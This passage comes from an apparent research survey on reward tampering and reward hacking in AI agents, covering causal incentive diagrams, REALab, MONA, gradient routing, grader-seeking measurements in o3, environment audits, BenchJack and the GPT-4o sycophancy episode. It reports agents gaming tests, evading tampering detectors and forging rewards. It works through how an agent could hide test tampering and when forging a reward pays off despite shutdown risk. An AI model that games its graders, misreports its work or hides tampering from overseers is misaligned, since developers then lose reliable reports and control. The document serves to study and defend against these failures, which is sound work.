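This looks like the hardest of the remedies to apply to a language model. Everitt and colleagues warn that people may not be able to read an agent's beliefs, and that those beliefs can change form as the agent learns. They also warn that the agent may not clearly distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. The developers of a coding agent would have to find the agent's belief about whether the ticket is resolved and keep it separate from its belief about whether the tests will pass.

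### Observations that shape a later decision

A diagram with one decision can't show why an agent might corrupt its own observations. Every observation has an arrow into the decision, so an arrow from the decision back to an observation would create a loop, which these diagrams don't allow. The diagram needs at least two decisions, with the first affecting what the agent sees before the second. The example agent might save a note on Monday and rely on it on Friday.

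To determine how an agent could gain by changing an observation, Everitt and colleagues trace the causal paths from the observation to the reward. If every path passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent can gain only by making the observation more informative. If some path avoids those decisions, the agent may gain by giving the observation a particular value, whether or not that value is accurate.

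By this rule the agent has no reason to save a false note, because the note affects its reward only through the agent's later decisions. A false note is more likely to be a mistake or the work of an outsider. The agent can have a reason to tamper with test output, however, because the same settings determine what it reads and what the grader records, and they can affect its reward through the grader without going through its later decisions. An agent that alters the settings to change the recorded result also corrupts its own information as a side effect.

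An agent that planned ahead could avoid this drawback. On the grid, the fake pictures block the agent's own view too, so it does best to memorise the route to the goal area before putting them up. A coding agent could run the real tests first, use what it learned, and alter the tests just before submitting. The tampering would then show only in the repository, since the agent's earlier test output would look normal.

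The rule about notes has an exception that matters for an agent in continual training. Everitt and colleagues model decisions that serve different reward functions as though different agents made them, and an agent can have a control incentive along a path through another agent's decision. If retraining gives Friday's version of the example agent a different objective from Monday's, Monday's version might gain by leaving it a misleading note.

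The mathematics is less complete when an agent makes several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) covers diagrams in which, roughly, the agent still has any past information that would help with a later decision. An agent that starts each ticket with only its notes may not meet that condition. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) makes progress on the remaining cases but doesn't settle them.

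*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models to agents that make recurring decisions, and lets them include how memory is formed instead of assuming that the agent remembers and reasons perfectly. That would suit an agent that writes its own notes, although the paper's worked examples come from economics, such as how much a household should save.

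*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies the control criterion to a training method. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn credit for every later reward, so the agent may have a control incentive on every later state. Under MONA, an action earns credit only for the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. *MONA* proves that this removes control incentives on later states and rewards. If the example agent edited the test settings in step 3, it would get no credit for the false pass in step 20. It could still get credit for the edit itself if the overseer mistakenly approved it.

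### When false rewards look true

So far the analyst has known which arrow carries the corruption, but often the agent and its developers have only the rewards as evidence. Everitt and colleagues modeled this situation in 2017 with a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, which distinguishes true rewards from observed ones. It adds a corruption function to a standard model of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state.

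Their mirror-world proof, described earlier, showed that an agent can't learn the true rewards if any pattern of corruption is possible. A second theorem shows that it isn't enough to assume that corruption is rare. Suppose an agent can reach every state and stay there, most states are good, and only two of the $n$ states that might be corrupt really are. In the worst case, its average regret per step still approaches

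$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With 100 such states that is 0.99, out of a possible 1. The agent settles in the state that looks best, but it would make the same observations in a world where that state is the worst and a poor-looking one is the best. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true rewards does just as badly for almost any starting beliefs.

The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so its only information about a corrupt state's reward comes from that state. Everitt and colleagues show what changes when the agent can also observe a state's reward from elsewhere. In a simple example, two states, A and B, are each worth 0 or 1, and corruption affects observations made from at most one of them.

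| | Observed from A | Observed from B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports only on itself | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state reports on both | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would mean that the reports from both states were false. More generally, when reports from up to $q$ states may be false, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the right answer.

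The example agent's test reward is self-reporting, because the tests that score a repository are inside it. A grader with its own copy of the tests would score the repository from outside. The developers could also use a majority vote among reviewers. Three reviewers would be enough if at most one could be wrong. But if all three read the same persuasive explanation, they may all be wrong together, which is another form of the common-cause problem from the fault tree. Then $q$, the number of reviewers who could be wrong, is 3, and the vote needs at least seven reviewers, four of whom haven't read the explanation.

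### Explanations about things nobody can see

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, extend the diagram to show which variables the developers can't observe. These variables are latent for the developers. Feedback can't depend directly on a latent variable, so it has no arrow into the utility node. For the example agent's developers, the true resolution is latent.

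One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the developers check its answers against another weather station, the best policy is to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from other measurements. If they check its answers against the jammed gauge, the best policy is to keep reporting no wind. The agent could know the gauge is wrong in both cases, but it would gain by saying so only in the first.

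They then prove that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct. During training, an agent that reports what it believes can give the same answers as one that predicts what its evaluators will accept, so the feedback can't distinguish them. Their answers may differ later. Suppose the developers check every training ticket perfectly. One version of the example agent learns to say whether the ticket is resolved, and another learns to say what a checker would conclude. After release, a checker overlooks the fault on 29 February, and only the first version reports it.

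The theorem rules out a guarantee, and it limits how much the developers can expect from better tests and more careful users. It doesn't show that the dishonest version is more likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of a model.

### What the analyst has to get right

All of these results take the diagram as given, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes in calling the analysis descriptive. If the diagram omits a real influence, the analyst may conclude that there is no incentive when there is one. For instance, the example agent's diagram has no arrow for code that interferes with the test runner. An unnecessary arrow only causes a false alarm, so including doubtful arrows is safer. HAZOP rows and STPA scenarios are good places to look for them.

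In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues reply that the causal links often follow from how people designed the agent and its objective. This is reasonable for the test reward, since the developers built the grader, but less reassuring for approval, which comes from a user they did not design.

The diagram also needs the right variables. Even when the grader has its own tests, the example agent could hard-code the answers, but its diagram doesn't show this because it has no node for the code the agent writes. Without that node, every remaining path to the recorded result passes through the true resolution, so the test reward looks safe. Adding the node reveals a path from the decision through the code to the recorded result that bypasses the true resolution.

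*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) includes an algorithm that would automate part of drawing the diagram. Given a causal graph and the value each variable contributes, it adds the utility nodes and their arrows. Someone still has to supply the causal graph, and the code was missing from that graph.

Continual training makes the graph harder to draw. The diagram can't contain a loop, but an analyst can unroll training into rounds, so that the reward in the first round affects the model's weights, and the weights affect its decision in the second. This keeps the feedback that an analyst has to leave out of a fault tree. However, *Agent Incentives* notes that causal diagrams are hard to use for relationships that change over time. If the agent learns a new way to affect the test machine, an analyst has to notice and add an arrow to the diagram.

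The last assumption is that the agent maximises the stated utility. Everitt and colleagues defend it as a guide to how agents will behave as they become more capable, but accept that training methods, data and chance also shape what an agent does. A real agent might never try altering the tests, even though a perfect maximiser would do so on every ticket for an extra 0.2 points. Training can also produce tampering that a perfect maximiser would avoid. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents learned to manipulate their reward signal even though solving the task would have been optimal.

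## Whether trained agents follow the incentives in the diagram

An incentive diagram describes an agent that has its best policy. Training produces a policy that did well on what the agent happened to try, and this policy may be quite different from the best one. Experiments since 2020 have tested how closely trained agents match the diagrams' predictions.

### A reward the agent could pick up and carry

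In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world without this protection. A program records each reward by setting the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads that distance. But the agent can also push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

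*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained several agents on a main task in which they collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large one is worth 10 but ends the episode, and it sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The paper counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

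| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

As a diagram would predict, the ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. When the reward was out of reach, the agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent probably comes from bumping into them.

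Penalising tampering can teach an agent to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But the penalty left the path from the blocks to the reward in place, and the agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

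Decoupled approval replaces the reward with a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. At each step the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate the second. The rating comes back through the blocks, which the first action may have disturbed, and the trainer uses it to make the second action more or less likely.

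Suppose the agent tampers on 10 percent of steps and tampering adds 10 to the recorded rating. The supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0. If the agent asks about the action it takes, the recorded rating is 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, the rating has the same 10 percent chance of being corrupted whichever action the agent asks about. Honest work then averages 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 and tampering averages 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so honest work still rates one point higher.

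More generally, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's rating of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the error that the action actually taken adds to it. If $c$ doesn't depend on $k$, the expected update is the same as it would be without any corruption:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)]$$

The error drops out because adding the same amount to every action's rating favours none of them.

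Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real cases. It fails when an action raises the ratings of actions like itself. If the example agent persuaded its users that skipping an unreliable test is good practice, they would rate skipped tests more highly in any change they were asked about.

The method lowered the score only slightly in the apple task, from 14.8 to 13.7. But the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, which the developers of a real agent would not have. People would also find the ratings harder to give, since they would have to judge changes the agent had proposed but never made.

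The diagrams can miss differences between agents that affect tampering. A second version of decoupled approval, which estimates each action's value, corrects for how often the agent asks about each action. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 percent, even though the supervisor's ratings followed the same rule and an analyst would have drawn the same diagram for both agents.

### Training that credits one step at a time

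The apple task also included short-sighted training without decoupling, where the trainer credited each action only with its own approval. The agent tampered if its route to the apples took it past the blocks, but it didn't seek them out. The method in *MONA* relies on the same effect, crediting each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge how useful the step looks for the rest of the task without seeing what happens next.

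Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which those tests scored. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code passed. This earned a high recorded score but a low score on hidden tests. Training with MONA instead lowered the recorded score and improved performance on the hidden tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a competent model would learn to write such tests.

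In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model performed about as well as a model could without using nationality.

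The third task is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original team's released data. A neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated this way in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

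These results match the diagrams, in which MONA removes the path from an early action to later rewards. The researchers also deliberately produced a failure that fits the diagrams. They based approval in the loan task on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. This made approval depend on the outcome, and the model went back to encoding nationality.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. In the grid, when the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed credit from more steps ahead to do the task well, which also made cheating more likely. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answers.

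Approval in the grid came from a known good policy. Heath replaced that policy with two classifiers that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the results come from single runs. An agent that can do so little has few chances to cheat, so this is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

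### Paths that training never tried

In each of these tasks, an agent could discover the tampering by trial and error during ordinary training. It is less clear what an agent will do about a path it never tried.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could find such a path by reasoning. If people send a large reward when something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and nothing it observes can refute this. The example agent's history fits both "passing tests and approvals earn reward" and "a number in the log earns reward".

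An agent that plans ahead could test which explanation is right by forging the number. Suppose honest work earns 1.1 points per ticket, a forged log would earn 1.5 if the second explanation is right, and a failed forgery earns nothing on that ticket. With 1,000 tickets to go, one attempt risks 1.1 points for a possible gain of 400, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above about 0.3 percent. If the developers would shut the agent down after a failed attempt, the agent would risk 1,100 points, and the chance of success would have to be above 73 percent.

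The argument depends on the paper's assumptions, and Cohen asks in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about any sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes. Under the conditions of their proof, the danger comes from competence, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also accept that most recorded reward hacking has been harmless.

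Alexander Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the premise that a trained agent would seek reward at all. On this view, the training process uses reward to strengthen some behaviours over others, and the agent need not want it. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the point, a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

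The arithmetic of training gives this view some support. In the simplest methods, each update adds up terms of the form

$$\text{reward} \times \nabla \log \pi(\text{action taken})$$

An action that the agent never takes contributes no term to the training update, whether it would have earned 1 point or 1,000. In the REALab experiments, agents never learned that tampering was possible when the blocks were too far from the apples. The researchers had to move the blocks closer to study tampering, even though the diagram was the same for both layouts.

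Cohen and Turner would both expect an agent to keep using a path that has yielded high reward. For an untried path, Cohen's argument implies that a capable enough planner will take it once the expected gain exceeds the risk, while Turner's implies that the agent will avoid it unless something it learned elsewhere carries over. The apple-collecting agents can't settle this, because nothing in their training gave them general knowledge about how rewards work. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about graders and rewards before their reinforcement learning begins.

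### Where training history predicts better than the diagram

In one run of the loan experiment, the model did not behave as its incentives would predict. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. An ideal optimiser would have mentioned it, but the ordinarily trained model still left it out and kept encoding it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely earned that reward during training.

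Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found other mismatches when they converted a set of classic small-grid safety tests into text. In one test, an agent does better on the hidden safety measure if it doesn't avoid an interruption tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on that measure, about the maximum, but only because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. Its observed reward was slightly negative. An analyst who saw only the safety score could have concluded that the model accepts interruption.

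They then trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The gap between observed and hidden reward widened because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early and then stopped exploring. Prompting them to explore and assigning credit more precisely to individual steps didn't fix this. The result is bad for safety in those grids, but for the reason Turner's view suggests. The models kept the behavior that had earned reward first, even where a safer strategy existed.

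Ward, Hu and colleagues, including Turner, go further in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) and use this dependence on training as a defence. In their main task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and return both its solution and the test that checks it. The model can cheat by making the test trivial, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. A monitor detects only the trivial tests. After preparatory training on examples, the model cheated 4.7 percent of the time.

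When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor flagged, trivial tests disappeared. But the model went from deleting the rule in 1.6 percent of its answers at the start to deleting it in about 26 percent, and it would have looked honest to a developer relying on the monitor.

Their alternative does not change the reward. They add two sets of new neurons to the model, then train only the second set on answers the monitor flags and both sets on the rest. They also train the first set by itself on separate coding problems that offer no way to cheat. Before release, they delete the second set. Every kind of cheating then fell to nearly zero, and the share of problems solved without cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than for the starting model.

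The reward favored cheating throughout, so this model's diagram has the same paths as that of a model that cheats. The released model still didn't follow the incentive. But the method needs a monitor that catches some of the cheating. The tasks were also small, and the researchers knew every way to cheat on them.

### Models that act on what they believe about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran the most direct test of whether a model will pursue reward along a path it hasn't been trained on. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for helping its user when both goals require the same actions. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs so that the two goals required different actions.

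In one experiment, researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which graders prefer one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how closely the style of the code matched the graders' preference. The documents described only what users and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because some models recognise that as a test.

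The method was first tested on models deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users still tended to favour the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the pull towards the grader grew as training went on. The pull between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, but the results on the other two were mixed.

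Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but the task was hard to finish without it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

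This is difficult to explain as a collection of rewarded habits, because no grader had ever rewarded these models for following the preferences in the documents. They learned of a new way to earn reward by reading about it, and the late version acted on it far more than the early one did. A path in a diagram can affect the behavior of a model like this as soon as the model believes the path exists, even if it has never tried it.

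However, the result falls short of what Cohen and colleagues predict, because choosing the quotation marks that a grader likes doesn't interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also don't claim to know whether the model values reward for itself or as a means to something else. The effect depends on the model and its training, which fits Turner's view better than the idea that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. In Kimi K2.5, an open model, the average shift towards the grader's preference was only 2 percentage points on one coding style.

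Some evidence also comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so that representation had helped the model earn reward.

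### From one kind of cheating to another

If cheating on one path made an agent more likely to take others, a developer could not judge the untried paths separately. Højmark and colleagues tested this with two models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The training raised the average pull towards the grader, measured on a harmless choice of coding style, from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat had made both models more responsive to graders in general.

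In 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and others, cited by Højmark and colleagues, training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable reduces this effect, apparently because the model is then less likely to associate earning reward with defying its developers. It doesn't always prevent bad generalisation, however. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that reward hacking generalises widely.

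Generalisation can also help. In the smaller tasks that Ward and colleagues studied, routing the detected forms of cheating into the removable neurons was enough to suppress the undetected forms, presumably because the model had learned something common to both that the researchers could delete.

Suppose the developers find that the example agent has been disabling tests, and they close that path to the reward by giving the grader its own copy of the tests. If months of reward for disabled tests have made the agent attend to whatever the grader checks, it may now be more likely to take other paths in the diagram, such as misleading users or interfering with the test machine, even if it has never done either. The developers would do better to return to weights from before the cheating began than to close the path and continue training. They should also treat any path the agent could learn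 about from documentation or its own notes as one it might take, even if it never took that path in training.

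## Corrupted rewards and observations on record

Developers who want to know which paths an agent might take can start with what other agents have done. General Reasoning, a company that trained a language model called Avalon-M1-Mini to work in teams, provides an unusually full record. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model and share one reward.

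### An audit of 147 training environments

The teams trained in 147 environments. Each environment is a collection of tasks with a program that scores the results, so each has its own reward channel. Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before training and then every one to three days during it. Each audit round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They made 305 fixes in the code repositories of 114 environments.

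In each round they looked for impossible events, such as a session with two final results, and for sessions lost to crashes. They searched the agents' commands for warning signs, such as reading the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant that one constant answer earned that score. Finally, they reconstructed the three best submissions from each environment to see what each one actually did.

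| Problem | What went wrong | Main repair | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Feedback or error messages showed answers or the names of hidden tests | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Recoverable solutions | Agents could find the solution in files, version history or online | Add tests at submission, remove later history, restrict the network | 14 |
| Delegation | A program that agents had to write from scratch passed its work to an existing tool | Check the source code and how it is built | 15 |
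| Lookup tables | A program stored the answers to public tests | Use fresh test cases | 2 |
| Constant answers | Giving one answer every time earned much of the score | Correct the score for chance | 16 |
| Poor reward design | Reward grew with the number of tool calls, or passive play did as well as active play | Reward only the final result | 11 |
| Crashed sessions | Memory limits or stalled servers ended the work | Set limits and recover from crashes | 49 |
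| Failed AI graders | The grading model timed out or gave no verdict | Apply fixed rules first, then limit retries | 11 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | References were wrong, or no solution could pass | Repair or drop the task | 34 |
| Faulty task lists | Lists changed order or contained empty tasks | Sort and filter them | 3 |
| Early endings | An input that earned no grade ended the task | Let the work continue | 24 |
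| Repeat submissions | The grader scored the same task again | Accept one final result | 48 |
| Clashes between agents | Several agents changed the same file or counter at once | Let one agent in at a time | 24 |
| Hidden results and false alarms | A check blocked honest work or concealed its result | Warn instead of blocking, and recheck | 23 |

The last column counts environments that needed at least one fix of that kind, and an environment can appear in several rows. It doesn't measure how often agents cheated, so an environment that leaked answers counts towards the 60 even if no agent used them.

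The first six rows are reward hacks, and most of the rest are ordinary faults, which also affect training. If a grader crashes and the environment returns a zero, the trainer treats the zero as a real result. Zarov and colleagues point out that such zeros tend to follow particular behaviour, so they bias learning instead of just adding noise. For example, if ambitious solutions run out of memory more often than less ambitious ones, training will favour the less ambitious ones.

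### High scores for constant answers

In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver. For one function, rejecting the input was correct in 93 percent of the visible tests, so a driver that rejected everything scored well. Rejecting everything accounted for about 80 percent of each of the three best scores (0.71 to 0.76), or roughly 0.6. The best legitimate driver scored 0.37.

Another task was to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that always printed "error" earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Some of these interpreters may simply have been broken, but training would reinforce the behaviour either way.

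One of the repairs was Youden's *J*, a measure of how well a program tells valid cases from invalid ones:

$$J = \text{share of valid cases accepted} + \text{share of invalid cases rejected} - 1$$

A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that guesses by flipping a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Only a program that can tell the cases apart scores above zero. Zarov and colleagues also recommend running deliberately useless submissions through every grader to confirm that they earn almost nothing. This check takes little effort and doesn't require predicting how an agent might cheat.

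### Closing one route and opening another

Several coding environments included the project's later history, which contained the real fix. Zarov and colleagues removed that history. In a later audit, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 sessions of an environment called OpenSWE. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Blocking the whole network would have stopped agents from installing software they needed, so the repair was a set of rules limiting which addresses each task could reach.

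Lookup tables led to a similar series of exploits and fixes. One environment changed the names and spacing in its public test programs to catch memorised answers, but an agent built a table that ignored both changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest work scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table miss 98.6 percent of the time, but Zarov and colleagues consider using new programs for every build the only complete fix.

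Safeguards also failed. In an environment that required a server written in Rust, one team's program just started a server written in Python. The restricted area meant to prevent this had never worked, and the grader had silently run everything without it. Zarov and colleagues considered refusing to grade work when the restriction failed. They decided against it because an agent could then break the restriction on purpose to avoid a bad grade, much as Composer avoided negative rewards by making invalid tool calls.

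They report that many classes of problem were first discovered through the agents' behaviour rather than in code review. This is good evidence for auditing during training, but weaker evidence against hazard analysis, because ordinary code review doesn't require reviewers to ask the same questions about every channel.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that looks for flaws in benchmarks before agents exploit them. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark produces its scores, search for eight classes of flaw, and build a submission that scores highly without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in 10 popular benchmarks, and its submissions got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks.

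Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task caused nearly all the damage. The most common of these were running the agent and the grader in the same place and trusting test output that the agent could alter. The example agent's test reward has both flaws.

Repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four were already better separated from the agent, and three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 percent on each. The others need a redesign, because patching the grader's code doesn't help much while the agent can still reach the grader.

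BenchJack's near-perfect scores show that a determined attacker can exploit benchmarks, but they don't measure how often agents do so unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite a reported case in which the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct benchmark answers by copying fixes from version history.

### Wrong changes that pass the tests

Separating the agent from the grader doesn't help if the tests are too weak to detect a wrong change. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests are this weak. A November revision corrected some of the main figures in the original June version.

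Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems, and asked a language model to write changes that would pass each task's tests without solving the problem. Since a passing change might still have solved the problem, Rajan compared each one with the reference solution, the fix the project adopted, to check whether it was a hack.

To compare the two changes, a program first checked whether they were the same apart from details such as spacing and comments. If they weren't, another model wrote a short script that ran both on 6 to 12 inputs. A change counted as wrong only if it gave a different result from the reference on at least one input. For the date converter described earlier, 29 February would be such an input.

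| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing change | Tasks with a passing change that differs from the reference | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the problem describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The June version counted 14 tasks for the first model. The check lowered that figure to 11, because the model had passed three of the tasks only by submitting the correct fix.

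Both models faced the same tests, so the rise from 22.4 to 57.8 percent came from the stronger attacker. The tasks on which the stronger model succeeded varied between runs, and across its three runs it found a wrong change for 35 of the 49 tasks, or 71 percent. A task that no attacker has beaten may still be beatable, so a hackability rate means little unless it is reported with the attacker used and the number of attempts.

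The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Both models saw the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix to avoid. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32 percent, and 31 percent of its passing changes were the reference solution. Solving a small problem may be the easiest way to pass its tests. The model might also have remembered some fixes from its training.

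The target of the attack also matters. BenchJack got a near-perfect score on the same benchmark by attacking the scoring system that all the tasks share, whereas Rajan's attackers wrote a wrong fix for each task.

Two programmers can solve a problem in different ways, so a different result isn't always wrong. The last column of the table is therefore the safer estimate of how many tasks reward bad work. The sample is also small and comes from only two software projects.

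### False rewards in real training data

Rajan applied the same check to data that developers had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each example was included because its change had passed the tests. Of 873 changes that differed from the reference text, 169 gave a different result on an input the problem described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of those to be wrong, or 6.9 percent of the 873. A second AI reviewer agreed on 56 of them and added others, giving a range of 6.4 to 10.5 percent. No person checked the labels.

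One of the wrong changes detected the tests' random numbers and returned prepared answers. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens. A more recent training set, Open-SWE-Traces, had a lower rate, 2.3 percent.

Wrong changes in finished work are also less common than successful attacks. On the DeepSWE benchmark, an attacking model found a hack for 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing changes by five leading models, AI reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. Rajan's method would have missed some wrong changes, but the gap suggests that these models usually solved the task even where they could have cheated. An agent that keeps training on such tasks might start to cheat more often.

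Repairing weak tests proved harder than finding them. A language model wrote new tests to catch the known hacks, but 61.9 percent of those that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution, so they would penalise correct work. A second model judged whether each new test would stop its hack. Of the positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the test, nearly half were wrong. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired when only one was.

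Rajan's own tools also produced false results. A later run overwrote the file of known hacks, so some repairs targeted the wrong hacks. Another script applied only the parts of a change that fitted, then ran the tests as if the whole change were present. Neither fault raised an error. After correcting both faults and running every test, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong changes in the first training set.

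### A reward for pleasing users

Deployed systems have had similar problems. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

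*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how large each signal's effect was.

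Some invented numbers show how such a change can tip the balance. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count half as much as the main signal, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.10 \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.05$$

and training favours honesty. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer gets 1.4 and the flattering one 1.5. The users rate exactly as before, but training now favours flattery.

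This is reward misspecification rather than tampering, since the ratings correctly recorded what users liked. The example agent's approval reward has the same weakness.

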